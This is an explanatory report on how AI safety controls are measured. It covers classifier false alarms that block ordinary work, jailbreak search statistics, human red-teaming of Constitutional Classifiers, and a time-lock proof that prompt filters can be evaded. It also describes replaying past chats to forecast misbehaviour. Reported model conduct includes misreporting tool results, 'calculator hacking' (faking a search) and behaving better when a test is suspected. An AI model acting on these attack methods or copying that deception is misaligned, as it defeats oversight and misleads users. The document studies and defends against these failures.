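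Reports from outside Anthropic suggest that the false alarms were noticeable. Silicon Canals quotes Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, as calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". According to *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5*, users complained that the filters were blocking ordinary software work after the model returned from a suspension under US export restrictions. Such complaints cannot show how common the false alarms were, because people who have problems are more likely to post.

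*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some of their test prompts or sent them to Claude Opus 4.8. A benchmark score for the product could therefore reflect a mixture of two models. The mixture would depend on the benchmark's subject, so the score might not predict how well the product works for users who ask about other subjects.

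Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* partially ranks the classifiers by false positive rate. As of September 2026, rates were lowest for the classifiers covering biology, the development of frontier language models, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor). Cybersecurity is not on that list, and the page warns users to expect frequent switches to a weaker model even on routine security tasks. The page gives no rates, so a security company cannot use it to estimate how many of its requests the weaker model would answer.

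According to the same page, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory. A user can therefore trigger a switch with text that someone else wrote. This matters most for agents, which read a lot of such text. After a switch, the conversation stays with the weaker model unless the user changes it back, so a false alarm early in a long task can affect many later answers. If the user does change it back, the original request may trigger another switch because it is still in the history.

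Anthropic also uses activations to monitor the model itself for misconduct. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that this is becoming more important as newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That judgement does not apply directly to probes that screen users' requests, because those probes have a narrower task and many labelled examples to learn from.

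## When someone searches for prompts on which a control fails

Someone trying to get a forbidden answer needs only one prompt that works, so their chance of success depends on how many prompts they try as well as how often the control fails.

### Repeated tries

If a control fails on a share p of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is

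1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a control fails on 0.5% of tries, an attacker who makes 100 tries has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. With 1,000 tries, the chance is 99.3%. The average number of tries up to the first success is 1 divided by the failure rate, or 200 here. If the control fails a tenth as often, the attacker needs ten times as many tries on average, but the chance of success still approaches 100% as tries increase.

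Real attempts are not independent, because similar prompts tend to get the same result. If the 100 tries are ten wordings of each of ten ideas, and every wording of an idea gets the same result, the attacker has only ten independent tries, and the chance of at least one success falls from 39% to 4.9%. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) allow for this in *AI Security Leaderboard* when they estimate what it costs to break a model's safeguards. They count ten working jailbreaks that are minor variations on one idea as roughly one.

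A skilled search is much more likely than a random one to find a prompt that defeats a control. Timm and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI compared 1,000 random combinations of 67 mostly public jailbreak components with 500 combinations chosen by experts. They call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations and 77% of the experts' were universal. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. At the Gemini rates, ten independent random tries would have a 17% chance of producing a universal jailbreak, while ten expert tries would almost certainly produce one.

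Attackers can also learn from a model's answers. Cisco compared single prompts with attacks that continued over several messages. The success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% against GPT-5.4 and from 2.19% to 11.16% against Claude Opus 4.5, but it fell against all three of Amazon's Nova models.

Developers can also respond during a search. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more requests from users the company has flagged as high-risk, which should make their later attempts less likely to succeed. The formula's figure can therefore be too high or too low, depending on how varied the attempts are, how much the attacker learns and how the developer reacts.

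A developer can measure repeated attempts directly instead of assuming they are independent. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an automated attacker gets n attempts and adapts to the model's answers. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI ran this test without its production classifiers, so it measures one layer of protection. The jailbreak tests of steering described earlier used prompts fixed in advance, so they give an average over known attacks and could miss attacks that a determined attacker would find.

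### Users who rephrase

Many people retry after a refusal without trying to defeat the control. They may think the model misunderstood and reword the request until they get an answer. This falls between natural shift and adversarial selection, because the prompts that get through are partly selected for passing even though nobody is attacking the system.

Suppose 1,000 users each ask for something that a control should withhold. The control misses 10% of their first prompts, so 100 users get an answer. Half of the other 900 reword their request once, and 20% of the reworded prompts get past the control, which adds 90 users. The control has now failed for 19% of users, although its failure rate on first prompts was only 10%. Even if reworded prompts succeeded no more often than first ones, the control would fail for 14.5% of users.

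Rewording also lets users get answers after the control refuses a harmless prompt, so the share of users who never get an answer is lower than the share of harmless prompts it refuses.

This is an argument with invented figures, not a measured result. To test it, a developer could search conversation logs for refusals followed by a similar request, then check which of the later requests were answered but should have been refused. A test set made only of opening messages, like the one in the LENS experiment, cannot show the effect. Selection could also distort retraining. If a developer labels every prompt that passed as harmless, the classifier will learn to accept the wordings that got past it.

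### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic designed its Constitutional Classifiers to withstand deliberate searches for prompts on which they fail. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which starts from a written list of what the model may and may not help with. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, permit explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

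A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers for every category on the list. Software expands this set by translating the examples, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreaks, and another program generates new attacks. Sharma and colleagues add ordinary harmless material to limit false alarms. They then train one classifier on these examples to screen prompts and another to screen answers as the protected model writes them.

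With this method, developers can train on attacks without waiting for them to appear in real traffic, and they can generate new examples when the rules change. The training data still covers only the variations that somebody thought to include, so Sharma and colleagues paid people to look for others.

The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got it to answer ten forbidden questions about weapons. About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports showed the prototype answering all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model, though nine showed it answering more than six at that level.

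One other report had seemed to be a complete success, but a software fault had let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier flagged an answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the fault.

The prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on claude.ai, far too much for a real product. Sharma and colleagues then trained classifiers that took less compute to run, using rules about chemical weapons only. On a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, these raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The system blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds not used in training, compared with 14% without the classifiers.

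Those attempts came from an automated test, and nobody was paid to break the new version. The 2025 results therefore do not show that one system could both withstand thousands of hours of human effort and refuse few ordinary requests. The refusal rate also depends on how much the rules cover. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader set of weapons, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of real traffic.

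### Counting what testers find

Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report human attacks and refusals on real traffic for each of four systems. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused |
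|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in a chain | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The original design, in the top row, refused 0.073% of traffic in this comparison, not the 0.38% that Cunningham and colleagues quote from the 2025 paper. The new design therefore explains only a small part of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05%. The final system refused slightly more traffic than the two before it. Its clearest advantage is that it adds only 3.5% as much computation as the original design did.

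The lower rate of vulnerabilities in the final system could be due to chance. If the final system had been as weak as the original, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries. If discoveries were independent, testers would have found one or none about 12% of the time. But one tester's insight can lead to several discoveries, so they probably come in clusters, which makes the comparison even less certain.

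Using the rate per query as p in the earlier formula requires care, because most queries were steps in a longer search and a tester who had found a working method could reuse it. The totals also don't show differences between testers. One tester found the final system's only vulnerability in 30 hours, out of more than 1,700 that testers spent on that system.

Whether a search finds a failure also depends on who is searching. In the paid programme, no single attack on the chained classifiers got answers to all the target questions. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort. Cunningham and colleagues note that attackers typically find new ways around defences that used to work.

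### How much effort an attack takes

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to defeat the safeguards on leading models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. On the first, an expert took ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that produced answers to requests about biological misuse. Defeating the second system's safeguards took over seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

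This is roughly a fortyfold increase, but it applies to one of the most heavily defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on the institute's testing, gives about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. It also found almost no relation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks, and concluded that resistance depended mainly on how much work the developer had put into defences.

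Evidence from 2026 is mixed. In February the institute announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers have also automated their own searches, and OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

According to the security company Penligent's account of the GPT-5.6 documentation, the institute still found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones it learned of, and the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

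In July 2026, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks in the released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, or in Claude Fable 5. They did not test attacks that adapt to the model's responses, and OpenAI had already made its fixes. A model can therefore pass a large test of known methods and still be vulnerable to an expert who develops a new one.

The institute's testers also have advantages that outsiders lack. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes, its internal policies and the written reasoning of its monitoring models, and switched off some protections so they could examine others. An outsider might need much longer to find a prompt on which a control fails. But many people may be searching for one at once in a public product, and only one of them has to succeed and share the result.

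GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that difference may come from the choice of prompts. OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts for the fixed jailbreak tests in Astra's system card to defeat earlier GPT models, so it expected those models to score lower. The tests also measure the share of attacks refused, not the time an expert would need to find a jailbreak, so their results can't be compared with the institute's figures of ten minutes and seven hours.

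### Why no fast filter can catch everything

Better engineering may not be able to prevent every failure. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under certain assumptions, there are language models for which no efficient prompt filter can work.

Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a way of sealing a message so that anyone can seal it quickly but opening it takes a set amount of computation. The argument runs as follows:

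- A program that writes varied, innocent prompts makes random choices as it goes.
- An attacker seals a harmful instruction in a puzzle and uses the sealed message in place of those random choices. The result reads like any other innocent prompt.
- The model works backwards from the prompt to the puzzle, spends the time needed to open it and follows the instruction.
- A filter without that much time cannot tell the sealed message from random choices. If it accepts the innocent prompts, as a useful filter must, it will accept the disguised ones about as often.

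The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also requires the filter to run much faster than the model and to screen prompts without access to the model's internals. Ball and colleagues extend the result to slower filters, but only if the model and the attacker coordinate, for example through a shared secret key.

The theorem shows that such a model can exist, not that any commercial model behaves this way. Ball and colleagues accept that their model may be contrived, but argue that cryptographic weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real attacks, including the theft of over $60 million from programs on the Ethereum network in 2016.

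A filter that reads answers could still catch plainly harmful text if the model went on to write it. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about filtering answers, which holds even for filters that run for longer than the model. But the theorem applies where harm is hard to recognise, as in a business plan whose harmful effects are not apparent from the text. Step-by-step instructions for a weapon are easier to recognise as harmful.

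The theorem on prompts also doesn't cover activation probes, because they read the model's internals. This doesn't prove that probes work, and Google DeepMind's probes missed some attacks even without an adaptive search. The theorem rules out a guarantee from fast filters that see only the prompt, but it gives no estimate of how often people will find prompts that defeat a real filter.

### Raising the cost

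A control that attackers can eventually defeat may still prevent harm if defeating it takes long enough. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay when dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare.

The cost of finding a universal jailbreak varies widely between models. Timm and colleagues estimate it at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that an attacker using their approach would have to spend at least $14,200 to find one, if one exists. These estimates assume access to their software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay. An attacker can choose whichever sufficiently capable model is cheapest to jailbreak, which limits how much one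 company's safeguards can achieve alone.

Safeguards can help most against projects that need many correct answers. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all N of them is

0.6ᴺ,

which is 0.6% for ten steps and 0.004% for twenty. Someone without expertise may be unable to tell which answers are wrong, so trying again does not easily solve the problem. A universal jailbreak would raise the chance at each step towards 100% and remove most of this protection, which is why both papers on Constitutional Classifiers concentrate on preventing one.

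A successful jailbreak can still make a model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that had worked against the original classifiers. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and to 49% under the other. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable, so developers cannot rely on it.

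Developers can also limit how long a jailbreak remains useful. OpenAI reproduces jailbreaks that people report, changes its safeguards and tests them again. This works only while the company runs the model itself, because it cannot repair copies that people have downloaded.

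## Replaying real conversations before release

A company that already runs a chatbot can get better test prompts from people's conversations with its previous model than from any benchmark. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe their method, **Deployment Simulation**, in which OpenAI feeds past ChatGPT conversations to an unreleased model and counts how often it misbehaves. OpenAI uses these counts to forecast failure rates in ordinary use, and can check the forecast against real traffic after the release.

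### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model answer that message, in a setting as close as possible to the live product.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
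4. Have a grading model label every answer for each listed kind of misbehaviour, following fixed instructions. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real answers and compare.

Suppose someone sent four messages to GPT-5.2 and the third is sampled. GPT-5.4 then reads the first three messages and GPT-5.2's first two answers, and writes its own third answer. The fourth message can't be used, because the user wrote it in response to GPT-5.2's third answer. Each replay therefore tests a single answer. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

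Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four reasoning models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or misreporting what a tool returned. One is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

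The same graders produce both the forecast and the later check, so a good match between the two doesn't show that the graders are right. If they miss half of all harassment both times, the forecast can still match the check perfectly. A grader that wrongly flagged only one harmless answer in 10,000 would add ten cases per 100,000, more than the measured rate for self-harm. OpenAI had validated these graders for earlier system cards, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect.

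### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One uses OpenAI's set of difficult prompts, real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. The other assumes that each rate will be the same as the previous model's.

The difficult prompts cover nine kinds of disallowed content. Over three releases, the rates for these changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts predicted 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were for extremism, where they drew no unsafe answers from any model and so predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation got 9 of 10 right and the difficult prompts got 7. On the 14 smaller changes, the two methods did about equally well, with 8 right for the simulation and 9 for the difficult prompts.

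Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one release for which the researchers made their forecasts before seeing the outcome. The simulation got all four right. The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts as rates per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
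| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast in the table is impressive, because the simulation predicted almost exactly the tripling that occurred. The last forecast was seriously wrong. It had calculator hacking nearly disappearing, but the behavior became three times as common, which was 21 times the forecast rate. For disallowed content, the forecasts were too low in eight of the 11 categories, and in a safety test it is more dangerous to underestimate a problem than to overestimate it.

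OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports a median error across releases of a factor of 1.5. The correlation between forecast and actual rates was high (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), partly because rates differed widely between categories. For example, GPT-5.4 invented facts about 87 times as often as it gave unsafe help with self-harm, so even a rough forecast would rank the two correctly.

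The researchers had planned a formal comparison with the same-as-last-time forecast. For each kind of misbehaviour, let q be the forecast rate and K the number of cases among N real answers. The forecast's penalty is

−[K log q + (N − K) log(1 − q)] / N,

which is lowest when q equals the observed rate, K/N. The simulation had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average penalty was slightly higher (p = 0.66), so the test gives no evidence that it was the better forecast overall.

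This average depends heavily on the most common kinds of misbehaviour. The simulation's poor forecast for invented facts accounts for more than its entire deficit, so it would have been ahead without that category. Without its excellent forecast for misreported tool results, it would have been much further behind.

The simulation was more accurate than the forecast of no change for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. The result for those 11 makes the simulation look somewhat better than it is, because a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong when a rate changes a lot, and a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will. The simulation may still be useful as a warning that a rate is about to change.

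The test's history is also a reason for some caution. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts just before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the software and registered new ones six weeks later, before looking at the outcomes. Afterwards, they found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate for invented facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The mistake had favoured the simulation, and correcting it raised p from 0.20 to 0.66. They disclose all of this, and this report uses the corrected figures.

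The automated search for unlisted misbehaviour has succeeded once. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the search found it when the researchers later simulated that release. The behaviour was common in GPT-5.1, so this is weak evidence that the search would find rarer problems. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

### Where the errors came from

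A forecast can be wrong because conversations have changed since the developer sampled them, or because the replay differs from the live product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then had it answer its own users' conversations in the replay system. Let r(5.4 → 5.2) be the failure rate when GPT-5.4 answers old GPT-5.2 conversations, r(5.4 → 5.4) the rate when it answers its own, and r(5.4) the rate in the live product. Then

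r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

The left side is the total error of the forecast. The first bracket measures the effect of prompt shift, because the model and the replay system are the same and only the conversations differ. The second bracket compares replay with live use on conversations from the same period. If one bracket is above 1 and the other is below 1, they partly cancel.

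Across the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the change in conversations threw the forecasts off by a factor of at most about 2.5. The largest errors came from the mismatch between the replay and the live system. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, and the mismatch must account for a factor of at least eight of that error.

This is the most direct measurement available of how much natural shift matters for a widely used chatbot. A factor of 2.5 could turn 20 failures per 100,000 answers into 50, which is not trivial. But a developer whose failure rate is ten times as high in live use as in testing should probably check whether the test system matches the product before concluding that users have changed.

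Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the mismatch arose because they generated the replayed answers with different software from the live product's. They have since fixed this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.5 answered its own users' conversations in the newer replay system, the median error was a factor of 1.2. The larger errors were mostly in rare categories and mostly consistent with chance. But the newer system has less of a track record. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the software too much since making them.

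Replaying more recent conversations might reduce the error from prompt shift. For a typical category, a single model's failure rate varied more from week to week than failure rates differed between one model and the next. OpenAI also updated the system prompt during those weeks, so this variation doesn't prove that users' prompts were changing that quickly.

### What the factor of 2.5 leaves out

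The GPT-5.2 conversations date from 11 December to 31 January and the GPT-5.4 conversations from 12 to 26 March, so the measurement compares conversations roughly six to 15 weeks apart. Both sets come from a single product, which most people were probably using for much the same things in both periods.

More importantly, Williams and colleagues left out traffic from the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and the coding agent Codex, as well as conversations with file attachments, temporary chats and employees' chats. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The excluded traffic contains many of the prompts that cause trouble for safety controls, including long documents, code repositories and requests sent under another company's system prompt. A business that builds on the API can't assume that the factor of 2.5 applies to its users.

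Old conversations also can't contain uses that don't exist yet. If a new model can control a computer and its predecessor could not, nobody will have asked the predecessor to do it. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of robustness to sudden changes in a model's abilities.

The 2.5-fold limit applies to averages over all the sampled traffic. If a control became worse on long conversations and better on short ones, the overall rate could stay the same. The study did not report the error separately for each type of conversation.

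The result also does not extend to attackers. The sample contains the jailbreaks that people tried on the old model, in the proportions they tried them. The user's messages are also fixed, so a replay cannot show what an attacker would try after a refusal. OpenAI therefore describes the method as a complement to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately search for failures.

### Replaying an agent's work

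Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files, websites and other things outside the conversation. The developer may not be able to recreate these as they were. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk causing the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. When the new model issued a command, the second model generated a plausible result. The researchers gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code from the time of the session, a collection of past commands and their results, and read-only access to some network services.

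They then showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. When the simulator had no extra help, this judge mistook the simulation for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had all the extra help, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. That is a good result, but the researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator against this judge, and a different judge might detect other flaws. They had also chosen sessions for which they had the complete code, which are probably easier to simulate.

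There is some evidence that realistic tool results make forecasts more accurate, though they do not guarantee accuracy. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions this way, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. OpenAI has since used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in a simulation of GPT-6 Astra, which received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

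### Whether models take the replay for a test

Models can often tell when they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would with real users. Williams and colleagues checked whether models can tell that replayed conversations are tests. They showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations from three sources and asked it to classify each as real use or a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning from each conversation for statements that its alignment was being tested, and for any reasoning about how someone might be overseeing it.

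| Source | Classified as a test | Stated that it was a test | Reasoned about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Ordinary tests | 98.9–100% | 0–26.8% | 0.84–76.0% |

The ordinary tests were easy to recognise by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. In most of the few real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

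Replayed conversations drew slightly fewer remarks about testing than real ones. A reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests this is because unexpected events, such as tool errors, tend to prompt these remarks and may be more common in live use.

These figures are for GPT-5.2, and newer models may recognise tests more often. Apollo Research found higher rates of test awareness when it tested GPT-6 Astra. According to Transformer, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were therefore not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Replays might avoid this problem, but a developer would need to measure test awareness again for each new model.

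For misbehaviour such as inventing facts, the graders check the model's reasoning for signs that the false statement was deliberate. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Some of the fall in flags could therefore come from the graders having less evidence, although OpenAI's other alignment tests also found that Astra behaved better.

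### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders can't access ChatGPT's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. Across three models, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent conversations.

That loss is smaller than one might expect from prompts two to three years old, given how much the mix of prompts in WildChat changed within a single year. Perhaps many ordinary chat failures occur at similar rates across different kinds of prompts, so a change in the mix barely affects the average.

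Predicting which of two models will misbehave more is harder. When the researchers used WildChat to do this, they were right 63.9% of the time. This is better than chance, but an outsider who relied on it would pick the wrong model in more than a third of comparisons.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the work to five OpenAI models and showed where public chats fail as a substitute. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat's mostly short chats contain little work of this kind, and 3% of the sampled conversations contained only a greeting. 95% of the forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 or less, which is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but not to estimate the effect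 of a small improvement in a safeguard.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the graders, the average error for the dishonesty-related categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that forecasts of concealed uncertainty lost the most accuracy.

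Public conversations do allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and had GPT-5.4 flag answers it considered misaligned. For 11 of the models, the resulting ranking was almost identical to one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why, and suggest that both rankings may largely reflect ordinary faults such as poor handling of uncertainty. They also note that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

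### Replaying with one control switched on and off

Williams and colleagues forecast how whole models would behave. Their design could also test a single safety control, but they did not use it that way, so what follows is an inference from their method.

A developer would sort a random sample of real conversations into slices, replay each conversation with the control on and off, and have a grader label both answers. For a slice with n conversations, the benefit of the control is

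(1/n) Σ [f_off(h) − f_on(h)],

where h is a conversation cut off after a user message, and f is 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 if it is not. In the invented example below, the figures are harmful answers per 100,000.

| Slice (invented figures) | Share of traffic | Control off | Control on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chats | 70% | 40 | 10 |
| Long conversations | 20% | 100 | 80 |
| Long pasted documents | 10% | 200 | 260 |
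| All traffic | 100% | 68 | 49 |

The control prevents 28% of harmful answers overall but increases them when users paste documents. If pasted documents grew to 30% of traffic and short chats fell to 50%, the model would give 100 harmful answers per 100,000 with the control off and 99 with it on. The benefit would almost disappear even though the control had not changed. Comparing results by slice before release reveals this risk, which an overall comparison would miss. The developer would need a second table for harmless requests that the control makes the model refuse.

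Comparing two replays has an advantage over comparing a replay with live traffic, because many faults in the replay system affect both replays and can cancel out. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI similarly compares a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with one of GPT-5.5. Some faults would remain, however. For instance, if the replays left out attached files, a filter that screens those files would seem to do nothing.

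The procedure would differ somewhat between controls. To test a classifier that screens answers, the developer can generate each answer once without the classifier and then check which ones it would have stopped. To test steering, a system prompt or a decoding-time method, the model has to write a new answer with the control on, and two answers to the same message can differ by chance. Generating several answers with the control and several without it would show how much of the difference comes from the control. The grader should also be independent of the control, since a guard classifier and a grader built on the same model may overlook the same harm.

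Past conversations were shaped by the controls active at the time. If a filter blocked a message, the user may have reworded it or left, so the logs don't show how the conversation would have continued without the filter. Earlier answers in a long conversation also come from the old model under the old controls, so a steering vector that gradually changes a conversation's tone would affect only one answer in the replay. Replaying several turns with a simulated user could be worthwhile for such controls, even though it did little to improve the forecasts of Williams and colleagues.

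OpenAI has published two tests that come close to this design. For GPT-6 Astra, it ran difficult conversations about self-harm and violence with and without "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the second test, in which OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks where an agent had misbehaved and found that new monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI chose the material in both tests because it was difficult or had already led to failures, so the results can show that a safeguard helps with known problems. Estimating how often it helps, or gets in the way, in ordinary use would require a random sample of traffic.

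## How many test prompts are enough, and how to tell when they are out of date

A developer can replay 3,000 past conversations without seeing a failure and still release a control that fails thousands of times a day. The strength of evidence from a test with no failures depends on how many prompts the developer tested, how the developer chose them, and whether users still send similar prompts.

### What a test with no failures proves

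Suppose a control fails on a share p of prompts, and a developer tests n prompts drawn at random from the expected traffic. The chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the **rule of three**. If 3,000 random prompts produce no failures, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. In a product with 10 million conversations a day, that still allows up to 10,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to ten a day would take three million prompts without a failure. If the test finds failures, the limit rises to about 4.7/n after one and 6.3/n after two.

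*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to published safety tests. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a clean result, with no failures, still leaves a failure rate of up to 0.57% possible. A model that fails 0.1% of the time would get a clean result in 59% of such tests, and one that fails 0.05% of the time would do so in 77%, so a clean result does little to distinguish the two. Common failures are much easier to rule out. For a failure rate of 1%, 299 clean prompts are enough.

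Showing that a new version is better takes more prompts. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%.

The 0.1% limit is a share of all prompts, so a filter can meet it and still have a high false negative rate. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 3,000 contains about three harmful prompts. A filter that catches all three could still miss up to 63% of harmful prompts, because a filter with that miss rate would catch all three about 5% of the time (0.37³). Measuring the false negative rate requires a separate, much larger set of harmful prompts.

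Similar prompts also count for less than their number suggests. If a test set consists of groups of m related prompts, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of prompts is approximately

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 prompts give about as much information as 880 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%. Kaur recommends using this formula only as a rough guide and calculating the formal limit with a statistical model of the groups. The correction matters for chat logs because many conversations in collections such as WildChat come from templates.

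Collecting several answers to each prompt helps identify which prompts are risky, but it doesn't replace testing more prompts. In *The Instability of Safety*, a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority verdict of 20 answers on 92.5% of prompts, and the majority verdict of three answers agreed with it on 95%. A developer estimating the average failure rate usually learns more from one answer to each of 3,000 prompts than from three answers to each of 1,000.

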